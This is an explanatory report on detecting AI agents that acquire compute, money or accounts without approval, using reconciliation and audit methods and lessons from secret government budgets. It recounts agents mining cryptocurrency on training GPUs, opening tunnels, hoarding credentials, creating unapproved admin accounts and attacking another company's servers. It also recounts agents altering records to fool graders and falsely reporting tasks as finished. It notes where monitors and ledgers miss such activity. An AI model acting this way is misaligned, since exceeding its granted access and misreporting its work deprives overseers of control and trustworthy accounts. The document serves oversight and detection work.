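# Detecting unexplained resource acquisition by AI agents through accounting: lessons from secret government budgets

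## What are the accounts of an AI agent, and what could they reveal?

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps by running code and using tools or services. Definitions differ slightly. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, stresses that agents perceive and act on their surroundings with some autonomy, while *Agents of Chaos* (2026) emphasises planning and acting over multiple iterations. For accounting, the many steps matter most. A chatbot uses few resources to answer one question, but an agent that works for two days may rent servers, call other models thousands of times and pay for data, all of which is billed to someone.

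Companies keep records of this spending mainly to control costs. Some agents have taken computing power, money or accounts without approval, and an agent with an undisclosed project would need such resources too. Resource acquisition means gaining the use of computing power, money, accounts or infrastructure, whether by purchase, reassignment, gift, earning or theft. If people kept and checked records of an agent's resources as accountants do a company's books, the records might also expose a hidden project, even where nobody could read the agent's plans.

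### How an agent comes to hold resources

Every AI agent needs computing power, or compute, to run. Compute is usually measured in GPU-hours. A GPU-hour is one AI chip (a GPU) available, or in use, for one hour. It matters which one a record counts. If a team reserves a chip for a day and uses it for thirty minutes, that is 24 GPU-hours available but half a GPU-hour in use.

Most agents use chips that a person or a scheduling program allocates to them. The AI company Anthropic, for instance, built agents that search for ways to correct faults in other models. Each agent proposes a method, trains the faulty model for about 30 minutes on a single H200 GPU, checks the score and tries again. A hundred rounds of training would use about 50 GPU-hours.

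An API key is a secret string of characters that lets a program use an online service. If the service is paid, the provider charges the key's owner. Keys and passwords also determine what an agent can do. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) points out that ChatGPT can open a user's Google Drive only if the user has enabled a suitable tool and, for some tools, provided a login or key.

Opening a cloud account used to require a person. In April 2026 Cloudflare (2026), which hosts websites and applications, announced that agents could create an account, start a paid subscription, register a domain name and collect an API key on a user's behalf. The user must accept the terms of service and may have to grant permission, but no other step requires a human. The payments company Stripe vouches for the user's identity and gives Cloudflare a payment token, so the agent never sees a card number. By default,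 Stripe also limits spending to $100 a month per provider, so an agent that signed up with ten providers could spend $1,000 a month without exceeding the limit for any of them.

Agents now have payment cards as well. PYMNTS's *FinTechs Hand AI Agents the Company Card* (2026) reports that firms including Ramp, Mercury, Corpay and Sunrate issue company cards that agents use to pay vendors, book travel and buy supplies. Some agents pay from crypto wallets. AWS's *Agents that transact* (2026) describes a service, in preview since May 2026, that connects an agent to a wallet from Coinbase or Stripe, caps its spending for each session and logs every payment. Wallets can also be used without such a service. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) notes that whoever has the cryptographic keys controls the funds, and that no verified human identity is required.

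### One purchase, from approval to payment

The basic terms of accounting are easiest to explain with a small purchase. The figures in this example come from Stripe's *Issuing for agents*, a guide for businesses that give cards to agents, but the packing materials and the delivery charge are invented.

A shop uses an agent to buy what it needs to fill customers' orders. The manager approves $75 for packing materials for order 8821. This is an authorisation, meaning a recorded approval to use a stated amount of a resource for a stated purpose. Card companies use the word more narrowly, for the yes or no returned when someone presents a card, which we call "card approval". The shop issues a card tagged with the agent's identifier and the order number. When the agent tries to buy, the shop's software has two seconds to accept or refuse before default rules take over. It accepts $75, and the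 shop enters $75 in its ledger, a running record of what came in, what went out and what is held.

A day or two later the final charge arrives, and it is $92.

The shop now has its own ledger and two counterparty records, meaning records kept by the other side of a transaction: Stripe's transaction record and the supplier's invoice. Reconciliation means comparing two or more separately kept records of the same thing and explaining each difference, which here is $17. Stripe mentions several ordinary possibilities, such as a tip, a supplier that charged for a full order but shipped only part of it, or a mistyped amount. Say the invoice lists $17 for express delivery. The shop then knows where the money went, but it still has to check whether the charge was approved. If the manager had also approved delivery charges of up to $20, the difference is explained. If not, the $17 is the residual,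 the amount left unexplained after reconciliation. "Unexplained" here means that nobody can trace the amount to an approval that covers both its size and its purpose.

An audit goes further, because someone independent of the record keepers examines both the records and the things they describe. An auditor would read the approval, the invoice and the card record, then check the storeroom to see whether any packing materials had arrived. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, also publishes the rulebook that federal managers follow. GAO's *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025) states that managers should periodically count assets such as cash and equipment and compare the count with the records. For compute, the closest equivalent to a storeroom is telemetry, the automatic measurements from machines and networks,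 such as chip use, power draw and traffic.

Records of money alone would miss a lot, even if every figure were right. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents*, imagine a task that may spend $20 on one isolated machine with read-only access. The price, order and delivery receipt all check out, but the machine arrives with an administrator's credential and a connection to the outside network. In another example, an agent uses four aliases to sign up for four free machines when the rules allow one. In a third, the seller refunds a purchase but the access key still works. Zhu and Wang also prove that when identical transaction records can go with different resources, no monitor that sees only the transaction can reliably judge what the agent gained. An agent's ledger therefore has to list the keys, accounts and machines it holds, and what each of them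 permits, alongside the amounts of money.

### Four ways to use a resource

Suppose an agent has an authorisation for 100 GPU-hours in use, for testing a fix to a customer-service chatbot. Four different things might happen.

| Case | What the agent does | What is unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| Approved use | Runs the tests in 90 GPU-hours | Nothing |
| Accidental overuse | A faulty loop keeps the tests running to 148 GPU-hours | 48 GPU-hours: the purpose has approval, the amount does not |
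| Approved resources, unapproved purpose | Spends 70 GPU-hours on the tests and 30 on training some other model | 30 GPU-hours: the amount has approval, the purpose does not |
| Resources gained from outside | Runs the tests in 100 GPU-hours, and uses 30 more on a free cloud account it opened without permission | 30 GPU-hours: neither has approval |

Surplus GPU-hours count as unexplained even when a software bug used them. A checker who finds 48 surplus hours does not know about the bug yet, and even after somebody finds the loop that used them, the hours remain unapproved until a person with the authority approves them or writes them off.

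Diverting approved resources is harder to catch, because the total balances. If an agent is approved for 100 GPU-hours, uses all 100 and diverts some to another job, a company that reconciles only totals will find no residual. It would need records that tie each hour to a particular job. Ordinary purchases can have the same problem. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Put Corporate Card Spending Rules to the Test* (2026) gives the example of a company that approves a renewal with a named supplier. If the agent accepts a cheaper quote from a different seller, it stays under the card's limit but exceeds its authority. Many "unexplained" cases will be harmless ones like this.

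When an agent gets resources from outside the company, the company's ledger has no entry to question. The cloud provider has a record, but it looks like that of any other customer on a free plan. Outside resources count as unexplained only if nobody approved them. For example, an account that an agent opens through Cloudflare with the user's permission, for the user's task, is approved use.

### Why a hidden project leaves records

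The case for using accounts to find undisclosed projects starts from what *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for what agents do, calls a hard resource constraint: any agent with goals needs resources, and it needs compute to run at all, much as people need food. Unlike food, compute is always useful in larger amounts, because it lets an agent run more copies, take more reasoning steps and use more memory. So an agent might hide its plan from the people who run it, but it could not carry out the plan without chips, and the chips belong to someone who pays for the electricity and usually bills for their use.

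Banks, cloud providers and sellers of model access usually have no part in an agent's project, and they keep records because they want to be paid. *Beyond Training* (2026), which examines what regulators could require of AI services, found that all four vendors it reviewed produce a usage record for each request to a model, with counts of the tokens (fragments of text) going in and out. An agent with full access to its employer's systems could perhaps alter the employer's copy of these records, but that access would not let it alter the vendor's.

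Acharya (2026), in *The Two-Ledger Model*, shows how a company might use this. One ledger holds what providers billed. The other holds the company's own record of every model call, priced as it happens. For each provider, product and billing period the company subtracts:

difference = amount billed − total cost of recorded calls

Subtracting recorded calls from billed usage leaves the use outside approved channels. In a simulation with 20,000 business transactions, Acharya added some unrecorded spending, and the subtraction recovered it to within 0.24 percentage points. The study's own code generated the data, so the result shows that the arithmetic works but little about how messy a real company's records would be.

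The same reasoning applies to whole computing clusters. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) argues that if declared uses account for a high enough fraction of all the compute that a set of clusters consumed, then no large undeclared use can have taken place on those clusters. This conclusion covers only the clusters that somebody counted.

The argument can fail in a few places. A project that costs very little will leave almost no trace in anyone's books. The record-keeper may also be part of the scheme. *AS 2401*, a standard from the board that oversees auditors of American listed companies (the PCAOB), warns that a third party colluding with management may send the auditor a false confirmation. *Self-Sovereign Agent* describes a possible agent that earns cryptocurrency and spends it on services that accept it, as some sellers of model access already do. The host would still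 have a record of any server the agent rented, but no company would be missing money, so none would investigate.

Someone also has to compare the records. Stripe's guide suggests that agents do this themselves, matching charges to orders and disputing overcharges without a person involved. That is a sensible way to catch a supplier's mistakes, but it is useless against an agent with something to hide. Because human staff pose the same risk, GAO concluded long ago that the person who makes a purchase should not also approve, record and review it.

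### Why a residual is not proof of intent

A residual tells a checker that something is unexplained. It does not tell the checker what the thing is, or whether anyone meant it.

Acharya works through an invented month in which the recorded calls account for all but 7.4% of one provider's bill. Differences from the company's price list explain 1.1 percentage points of the gap, use near the edge of the billing period explains 0.8, and idle reserved capacity explains 1.5. The remaining 4.0 points have no recorded calls behind them. They came from a team of employees who were paying a model vendor directly with a company card, and no agent was involved. The figures would have fitted equally well if an agent had been secretly acquiring resources.

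The PCAOB lists a subsidiary ledger that does not reconcile with its control account among the signs of possible fraud, but notes that an unintentional accounting error may be the reason. Its rules distinguish fraud from error by whether the underlying action was intentional, and financial auditors do not make the legal finding that fraud occurred. This distinction is harder to apply to an AI agent because people disagree about whether words like "intended" apply to it at all. *Agents of Chaos* uses such language only to describe observable behaviour and makes no claim about inner states.

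The agent may have spent the 30 GPU-hours training another model because it misread its instructions, because an employee asked for the extra model and told no one, or because it was pursuing something nobody had asked for. Investigators would need the agent's logs, its code and interviews with the people around it to determine which explanation is right. The accounts provide an amount, a date and a place to start looking, which is useful because investigators would otherwise have to read everything the agent has ever done.

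A residual of zero does not prove innocence either. The PCAOB acknowledges that a well-run audit can miss a fraud, because false evidence may look valid.

### Why compare agents with secret budgets?

A secret budget is government spending whose amount or purpose the government withholds from the public and from most legislators. Overseers of such spending faced much the same problem as someone supervising an AI agent, because they had to judge activities they could not observe directly, often from figures supplied by the agency they were supervising. Some of them missed very large sums, including carry-forward, which is unspent money that an agency keeps for later years. The comparison is loose in places. Officials usually had legal permission to hide this money, whereas an agent has no such right, and a government department is full of potential witnesses, unlike a data centre. However,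 a data centre can measure its own activity in far more detail than any ministry can. Secret budgets are useful to study because investigators eventually learned what the money had paid for, so we can now ask which records had pointed to it and who could have read them.

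## Which AI agents have taken resources without permission, and what gave them away?

The clearest public case of an AI agent diverting computing power comes from a research team affiliated with Alibaba, the Chinese technology company. The team was training an agent, ROME, by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks repeatedly and training strengthens behaviour that scores well. ROME could run code and use tools on Alibaba's cloud inside a sandbox, an environment meant to isolate a program from other systems. At some point, GPUs that the team had assigned to training were mining cryptocurrency, or doing calculations in return for newly issued digital coins.

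### How the ROME team found the mining

*Let It Flow* (2025) reports that the team found out early one morning, when Alibaba Cloud's firewall, which checks network traffic against security rules, flagged a burst of violations coming from the training servers. Some were attempts to reach machines on the internal network, and others looked like traffic from mining software. The training curves, which are the graphs researchers use to follow a model's progress, had not alerted the team. The team at first suspected an ordinary security problem, such as a badly configured network rule or a break-in from outside.

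But the violations recurred at irregular times over several training runs. The team compared the times of the firewall alerts with its own telemetry and its records of the agent's actions. The strange traffic consistently coincided with the agent calling tools and running code, and the logs showed that the agent itself had started the steps that led to the traffic. In one instance, the agent had opened a reverse SSH tunnel, an encrypted connection that starts inside a network and lets an outside computer reach back in. The prompts contained no request for a tunnel or for mining, and the tasks needed neither.

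The team's account of the incident omits most of what an accountant would want to know, including the number of GPU-hours used, the dates, the duration, whether the mining earned anything and who controlled the wallet. The team wrote that the mining raised operating costs, but not by how much. They also described the incident without including the logs, so readers have to take the diagnosis partly on trust. Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* notes that neither the team nor Alibaba immediately responded to a request for comment.

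In terms of the earlier 100 GPU-hour example, ROME used approved resources for an unapproved purpose. The chips belonged to the training project, so a ledger of the GPU-hours available to that project would have looked normal. Whether a more detailed record would have shown the mining depends largely on how much of the cluster the mining used. Somebody should have noticed training slow down if it used a third, but the loss of a hundredth could easily have passed for ordinary variation between runs.

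### The warnings OpenAI missed

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks used shared internal infrastructure to exchange messages and reach the internet, though nobody had told them to. They then broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, identified 1,200 agents that had exchanged 70,000 messages, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). About 700 of these agents took part in the attack.

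The agents mostly gained access to the internet, other people's passwords and keys, and other companies' servers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that the shared messages let agents pool the computing power of test runs that OpenAI had meant to keep separate. Some agents stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting access and credentials in case the group could use them.

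OpenAI had several chances to notice. In late May an internal team saw an agent using the improvised message board and some forbidden internet access. On 27 June a security tool flagged suspicious network activity. Responders traced it to a cybersecurity test, and the staff on call advised that the run did not need to be stopped. Late on 4 July heavy traffic from the agents took down the shared service. Responders investigated the next day and found a user account that no human had approved. They took the service offline, repaired it and removed the agents' credentials, and testing resumed on 7 July. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand the message board's significance.

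The break-in at Hugging Face took place between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a worried customer. The investigation that led OpenAI to its own agents did not begin until 19 July, after another security alert about unusual activity involving the shared service's credentials. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored in an outside account. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after its own investigation, which had also turned up OpenAI's server name.

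Abnormal usage helped expose the agents only by accident, through the outage of 4 July, which OpenAI noticed because a service stopped working. OpenAI's account of the detection mentions no bill and no comparison of expected with actual use. Counting compute probably would not have helped, because OpenAI had deliberately given the agents very large budgets of reasoning tokens, the text a model generates while working out what to do. An agent that used its budget to attack Hugging Face could have stayed within the approved amount.

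Comparing the list of existing accounts with the approved ones might have worked better. On 20 July responders removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created and disabled 311 software repositories that agents had used for messages. None of these traced back to a human decision, so the comparison would have revealed accounts that nobody had approved. But an agent with administrator rights may be able to edit the list. OpenAI found that some models tried to erase or alter records of their own work to fool the automatic grader, though none of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors read.

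Outsiders' records also mattered. Hugging Face knew about the intrusion before OpenAI did. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) covers a separate episode, in which outside researchers used a dormant German wiki's edit history to reconstruct what OpenAI's agents had written there.

### Two bills that grew by accident

Overspending can be much more mundane. In May 2026 someone gave an agent full access to an AWS account and a deadline for scanning DN42, a hobbyist network on which people practise running internet infrastructure. Lan Tian (2026) recounts in *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42* that the agent first appeared on 9 May. It asked the network's administrators to handle its registration, saying its AWS key would expire the following week, but they told it to read the instructions.

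The agent chose five large servers, each with 48 virtual processors, and load balancers to spread traffic between them. It then ran its set-up template repeatedly, which duplicated all of this. The operator noticed about a day later, when AWS charged their card $6,531.30, according to InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* (2026). AWS later cut the bill to $1,894. People in the DN42 community estimated that a server costing $5 a month could have done the job.

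The operator had approved the task but not an amount to spend, so nobody had a figure to compare the spending with. AWS's billing data, which its budget alerts rely on, can also lag by up to 24 hours. Its activity log records the launch of a server within minutes, so a record of the overspending existed almost from the start, but nobody had set up an alert based on the log.

Another overspend built up gradually. An executive named Jenkins told Fortune (2026) that he had set up a prepaid balance for his AI sessions, which automatically charged his card $1,000 whenever it ran out. Each charge was valid under the rule he had set, and the overspending became apparent only when he saw the total. Many of his staff had spending limits and had to ask for more, but he had no limit. Jenkins blamed much of the waste on the choice of model and on agents that made mistakes or led him off topic.

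As far as anyone knows, neither agent was hiding anything, yet the person paying found out only by noticing that the money was gone. An agent with a reason to hide its spending would presumably be at least as hard to catch.

### The theft METR missed for three weeks

METR is a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models for dangerous abilities. In March 2026, outside attackers stole one of its API keys and used about $600,000 worth of credits over three weeks. The thieves were not an AI agent, but the theft is a useful test of detection because it involved heavy, unapproved use of a metered resource at an organisation where many people study how agents misbehave.

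METR (2026) traced the theft to a researcher's personal cloud server, where the researcher ran agents through a web application that required a Google login. The application was "vibe-coded", meaning that an AI model had written it from instructions in ordinary language. A flaw in the code silently disabled the login and left the application open to the internet for several days. METR suspects that the attacker was searching newly registered websites for this kind of mistake. The attacker asked one of the agents for its API key, and the agent provided it.

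The key gave access only to publicly available models, and METR believes the attackers saw no sensitive information. The models' developer had granted the credits for free.

METR gives three reasons for not noticing. Its staff were used to experiments that consume enormous numbers of tokens and, from testing unreleased models, to strange errors, many of which were unrelated to heavy use. Not every user of its internal dashboard could see data on rate-limited requests, which a provider holds back because an account is sending too many. And because METR was not paying, spending had no natural ceiling, and METR had no way to set a limit on keys of this type.

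The lack of a bill probably mattered a great deal. InfoQ describes a three-person agency that normally paid AWS $10 to $15 a month, until thieves took its access keys and ran up $14,000 in a single day. The card charge alerted the agency. The thieves at METR used about twice as much per day, nearly $29,000 on average, and kept going for three weeks. The agency's charge was also around a thousand times its usual monthly bill, whereas METR's stolen use was mixed in with large legitimate use. AI developers are much more like METR in this respect.

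METR's staff eventually recognised that the large increase in use did not come from any evaluation. They were in effect doing reconciliation, comparing measured use with the work that should have caused it, though METR does not explain what prompted the comparison. They then found the compromised server, shut it down and replaced its credentials. METR also alerted the developer that had granted the credits. The developer presumably had its own count of the requests, but a company that gives credits away sends no invoice and has less reason to ask who is using them.

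In February, weeks before the theft, METR (2026) published a description of its security, which included automatic escalation of any alert left unresolved for 12 hours and security tests and audits at least once a year. It would therefore be unfair to blame the failure on general carelessness. But escalation works only if something has raised an alert, and a yearly audit could have caught the theft only by falling in the right three weeks.

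Afterwards, METR tightened its rules on putting its keys or data on outside machines and introduced a security review for any application researchers want to make public. It expanded its monitoring and worked to remove the false alarms that had led staff to ignore warnings. It also added spending alerts to keys where possible and began watching for unusual key use. An outside security firm, Calif, confirmed METR's findings.

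An agent inside METR would have had some advantages over these thieves. It would already have had a key, could have timed its own work to coincide with a big evaluation, and might have used far less. But METR could have read the agent's logs, whereas it had little more than a usage total for the thieves.

Thefts like this are common enough to have a name, LLMjacking. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) puts the cost to victims at hundreds of thousands of dollars in fraudulent cloud bills. Agents now carry out some of the thefts. *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (Markovic, 2026) describes an agent that hijacks AI models left open to the internet and uses them to steal login details and mine cryptocurrency. But people built that agent for this purpose, so it is weak evidence of what agents do unprompted.

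### Security alerts or accounts?

A sceptic could fairly say that a firewall detected ROME and a security tool detected OpenAI's agents, and that accounting played no part in either case.

| Case | Resources taken or overspent | Time before the responsible organisation or person noticed | Record that started the inquiry | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | GPU time, amount unpublished | Unpublished | Firewall alerts | The training team |
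| OpenAI's agents | Internet access, credentials, use of outside servers | About a week after the break-in | Alert about unusual credential activity | Hugging Face first, then OpenAI |
| DN42 scan | $6,531.30 of cloud services | About a day | Card charge | The operator |
| METR's key | About $600,000 of credits | Up to three weeks | Increase in model usage | METR staff |

The sceptic is right about what happened with ROME. Nobody reported that GPU time was missing. The traffic at the firewall also looked like mining, which hinted at what the chips were doing in a way that a residual in the accounts cannot.

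But the firewall detected the agent's activity only because it sent unusual traffic across the network. If ROME had used the same GPUs to train another model and kept the results on the same machines, there might have been no forbidden traffic to flag. Comparing chip use with approved jobs might still have revealed the discrepancy, but nobody ran such a check, so the case is no evidence that one would have worked.

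The alerts were also easy to misread. Alibaba's team first suspected a configuration error or an intruder, and OpenAI's responders traced the alert of 27 June to a test and let the test continue. In both cases, comparing separately kept records revealed what had happened. The records were firewall times and agent logs at Alibaba, and two companies' lists of stolen credentials at OpenAI. Accountants compare financial records in the same way.

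Software that reads an agent's reasoning as it works is a stronger alternative to accounting. OpenAI had such monitors but did not run them on these tests. It says the current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. That estimate is somewhat optimistic, because OpenAI had improved the monitors using what it learned from the incident. The models had also written quite openly about their deceptions. An agent that kept its plans out of its written reasoning would still need to use the chips, so usage records would matter more in that case.

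### How able are agents to obtain money and compute?

The agents in these incidents were trying to do something else, or doing it badly. Researchers have also tested what resources agents can obtain when asked. RepliBench, which the UK AI Security Institute published in 2025, tests the smaller tasks an agent would have to complete to copy itself, including getting money and compute. Models at the time could rent servers from cloud providers but struggled to pass identity checks.

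That obstacle has shrunk. With a user's permission, an agent can now open a Cloudflare account if Stripe confirms the user's identity. Agents can also get around identity checks by using existing accounts. In July 2026, one of OpenAI's agents found 14 working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the public internet and shared them with the other agents, which allowed them to begin the intrusion without an identity check.

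There is less evidence that agents can earn enough to cover their own costs. *Self-Sovereign Agent* describes a hypothetical agent that would fund itself and, once its savings exceeded the cost of a copy, rent another server and install one there. Every part of this scheme exists in some form, but the paper is an argument about feasibility and does not report an agent that carried it out. The nearest real example here is ROME's mining, but without a figure for its earnings, we can't tell whether it could have covered even its own electricity.

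An agent's own account of the resources it has used can't reliably replace measurement, because it can be false even if the agent isn't scheming. *Agents of Chaos* describes a two-week study in which twenty researchers worked with agents under friendly and hostile conditions. They documented eleven cases, including uncontrolled consumption of resources. Several times, an agent reported that it had finished a task when the state of the system showed that it hadn't.

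Whether an agent that can take resources will do so seems to depend heavily on the circumstances. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model attacks the infrastructure around it during the same kind of cybersecurity evaluation. Giving the model the instructions and surrounding software that ChatGPT uses could cut the rate more than a hundredfold. In the original evaluation, agents that spent more effort on reasoning were more likely to join the message board. The evaluation included 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Anyone checking usage records by hand might therefore start with long, expensive runs on tasks that never get finished.

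## How do governments keep spending secret, and who may see it?

Governments have had far longer than AI companies to work out how to account for secret activities. The US rules are among the best documented, and they start from the same budget process that pays for roads and schools.

### From request to audit

An agency starts preparing its budget request about 18 months before the financial year opens on 1 October, according to *The Executive Budget Process*, a guide for members of Congress (Fiorentino and Riccard, 2024). The agency sends its figures to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which works for the president and can change them. The president must then send Congress one combined request by the first Monday in February.

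Congress provides money through appropriations, which are laws that fund stated purposes. An appropriation gives the agency what GAO (2005) calls budget authority, the legal power to make commitments that lead to payments now or later. Each commitment, such as a signed contract, is an obligation, and each payment is an outlay. Before the agency commits anything, OMB normally apportions the money, dividing it by quarter or by activity. According to the campaign group Protect Democracy, the Antideficiency Act forbids officials to spend or commit money before Congress has appropriated it, or to exceed the amount available.

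Suppose an agency requests $100 million for a radar station and Congress appropriates $90 million. OMB apportions half for the first six months and half for the rest of the year. In the ninth month the agency signs a contract for $80 million, and by the end of the year it has paid the builder $30 million. It still owes $50 million under the contract and has $10 million uncommitted. The terms Congress set determine how long the agency can keep that $10 million.

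The Department of Education lists "audit and evaluation" as the final phase of the budget process, after the agency has spent the money. For the radar station, an auditor would check the contract, invoices and payments against the appropriation and the station itself.

Plans change during the year, so Congress allows agencies limited room to move money. Reprogramming shifts it between purposes within one account, and a transfer shifts it to a different account. After either, spending no longer matches the law Congress passed, and anyone tracing the money needs a record of the move. When a programme is secret, that record, or almost any other in the chain, can be unavailable to the public.

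### Money in another agency's budget

The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) gets its money mainly through the defence budget, although it is not part of the Defense Department. *Intelligence Spending*, a 2007 Congressional Research Service report, traces this arrangement to the CIA Act of 1949. The Act let the CIA receive money from other agencies if the president's budget office approved, and spend it regardless of the limits on the original appropriation. Carl Vinson, a member of the House, said soon afterwards that the Act simply legalised what the agency was already doing, and that there was no other way to conceal the cost of an efficient intelligence service.

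When one agency lets another spend part of its appropriation, the Treasury ordinarily opens an account whose code identifies where the money came from, according to GAO's *A Glossary of Terms Used in the Federal Budget Process* (2005). But the early CIA transfers took place in secret, reportedly because members of Congress insisted on it.

The Air Force's "pass-through" is a more recent example. Each year the Air Force requests money that other organisations receive and manage. In the 2018 financial year this came to about $22 billion, just under half of the Air Force's procurement budget, according to a Senate committee report quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, a research group that has long campaigned against excessive secrecy. The Senate proposed moving the money to a defence-wide budget because the existing figures were, in its view, misleading, but House and Senate negotiators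 blocked the change. The federation thinks the pass-through may include CIA money, but the Senate report does not confirm this.

Anyone who estimated the price of Air Force equipment from the published procurement budget would therefore have started from a figure nearly twice the real one.

### Lines that explain very little

A public budget line can be almost useless for learning what the money buys. In 1985 a Pentagon budget document listed future funding for an aircraft project called Aurora but did not describe the project. Aviation writers speculated for years that Aurora was a very fast new spy plane. Ben Rich, who had run Lockheed's secret aircraft division, later wrote that it was a code name for money spent on the competition to build the B-2 stealth bomber.

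The secret version of a budget can also contain vague lines. In the mid-1990s, about 60% of the money for national intelligence programmes was in a category called "base", which the budget books that agencies sent to Congress barely described, so a legislator could see the amount and still have little idea what it would buy.

### A signature in place of a receipt

An agency normally needs a voucher to pay a bill, backed by evidence such as an invoice and proof of delivery. Section 8 of the CIA Act of 1949 makes an exception for spending that is confidential, extraordinary or urgent. The director of the CIA can certify the amount, and the certificate counts as a sufficient voucher. In the earlier shop example, this would be like replacing the supplier's $92 invoice with a signed note that someone had spent $92 properly. The ledger would balance, but an auditor with only the note could not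 learn that $17 went on express delivery.

Congress gave presidents a similar power over diplomatic spending in 1793, long before the CIA existed. In 1846 the House of Representatives asked President James Polk for records of certified payments made under his predecessor, John Tyler, and Polk refused.

A certificate at least identifies a person who is answerable for the money. This gives some protection against small-scale theft by staff, who must persuade the director to sign, but none if the director is misusing the money.

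### Special access programmes

A special access programme limits who may know about it more tightly than its classification level normally requires. The Air Force's F-117 stealth fighter, for instance, first flew in 1981, but the government did not publicly acknowledge it until November 1988.

A 1987 law requires the defence secretary to report on these programmes each year to the congressional committees that handle defence. But the secretary may leave out a programme if including it would harm national security. Officials call this a waived programme. The secretary must still give the information to the chair and the most senior minority member of each committee, so at most a dozen legislators would hear about it. They would have to judge it with little help, because few of their staff would have clearance.

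### Published accounts that officials may alter

In 2016 the Defense Department was preparing for its first full financial audits. It warned the Federal Accounting Standards Advisory Board (FASAB), which sets accounting rules for federal agencies, that following the normal rules would expose classified information. In 2018 the board issued its *Statement of Federal Financial Accounting Standards 56* (SFFAS 56).

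Suppose an agency spends $7 billion on equipment and $3 billion on buildings. Under SFFAS 56 it may publish $5 billion for each and give no explanation. The total is still $10 billion, so a reader who checks only the total will find no discrepancy, just as a company that reconciles only total GPU-hours will miss a diverted job. An agency may also report an entire organisation in another agency's accounts instead of its own, which can change the overall result for both. In March 2019 the Federal Accounting Standards Advisory Board (FASAB) added Interpretation 8, which permits further changes that can affect the overall result. Interpretation 8 is itself classified, according to *Classified Activities*, FASAB's public page on the project.

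Readers can't tell which agencies have changed their accounts, because every agency must print the same general warning that the rules allow changes, and none may reveal whether it has made any. The board reasoned that if only some agencies printed a notice, readers could identify the ones making changes and see when they started or stopped.

The CIA supported the new rule. The Pentagon's inspector general opposed it and asked whether agencies could now record false amounts to mislead readers, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Financial Accounts May Be “Modified” to Shield Classified Programs*. Kearney & Company, an accounting firm, wanted agencies to keep accurate accounts and either classify them or black out the secret parts. FASAB replied that other methods would not always protect the secrets, and that without the rule agencies might have to classify their entire accounts.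 Its chairman called the result a "practical solution", according to Government Executive's *Accounting Authority Finalizes Policy for Withholding Classified Budget Numbers* (2018). Still, blacking out a figure has a clear advantage over changing it, because readers know that they don't have the real number.

SFFAS 56 applies only to the public version. Agencies must follow the ordinary rules in the classified accounts they give to cleared officials, and FASAB expects them to tell a cleared auditor what they changed in the public version. However, FASAB dropped a proposed requirement that agencies keep documents allowing the altered amounts to reconcile, in aggregate, with the unaltered ones. The board thought this too detailed for an accounting standard and expected agencies to keep such documents anyway, and many probably do. But an auditor would need the reconciliation to distinguish a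 figure altered to protect a secret from one altered to hide a loss, so it seems odd not to require these documents.

### Who is allowed to look

Until the mid-1970s only a few senior legislators saw the CIA's budget. For some years Senator Richard Russell chaired both the Armed Services Committee and the subcommittee that appropriated defence money, so the Senate's two main checks depended heavily on one man. After revelations in 1975 about abuses by intelligence agencies, the Senate set up a permanent intelligence committee in 1976 and the House followed in 1977.

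These committees authorise intelligence spending, and the appropriations committees provide the money. The amounts are in classified documents, which the public cannot read. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Joint Explanatory Statement to Accompany the Intelligence Authorization Act* for 2026 notes that the secret schedule of amounts has the status of law, so an agency can break the law by violating it.

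In the United States, the National Intelligence Program covers the CIA and other agencies that serve national leaders, and the Military Intelligence Program supports the armed forces. According to the Congressional Research Service, the House intelligence committee oversees the national programme and shares oversight of the military one. In the Senate, the intelligence committee oversees only the national programme, and the Armed Services Committee oversees the military one. Other members of Congress may read the classified annexes to intelligence bills, but only in the intelligence committees' offices, and they can face sanctions for revealing what they read.

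Inspectors general work inside agencies and report to Congress as well as to the agency's head. Congress made the CIA inspector general's office independent by law in 1989, and the inspector general can demand records and question staff. The CIA's director can stop an audit to protect vital national security interests, but has to explain the decision to the intelligence committees within seven days. The defence secretary has a similar power over the Pentagon's inspector general. This is better than a plain veto because Congress learns which audits were blocked and so knows where to look.

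GAO is further from the agencies it audits and has weaker access to the secret ones. It stopped auditing the CIA in the early 1960s because the agency would not give it enough access to do the work. GAO can sue most agencies for records, but not for records of activities that the president designates as foreign intelligence. Under a 2011 directive, intelligence agencies are to cooperate with GAO in general, but usually to withhold information about core intelligence work that the congressional intelligence committees oversee. GAO staff with security clearances do review some secret weapons programmes.

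### What the public can find out

The US Constitution requires the government to publish regular accounts of its spending. William Richardson, a taxpayer from Pennsylvania, argued that the CIA Act broke this rule, and sued to obtain the agency's accounts. In *United States v. Richardson* (1974), the Supreme Court decided by five votes to four that he lacked standing, meaning the right to bring the case, because he had suffered no injury that set him apart from other taxpayers. The court therefore never ruled on whether secret spending was constitutional. Chief Justice Warren Burger accepted that this might leave nobody able to sue, and wrote that such matters were then for Congress and, in the end, for voters. This is somewhat circular, because voters would have to judge the spending without seeing it.

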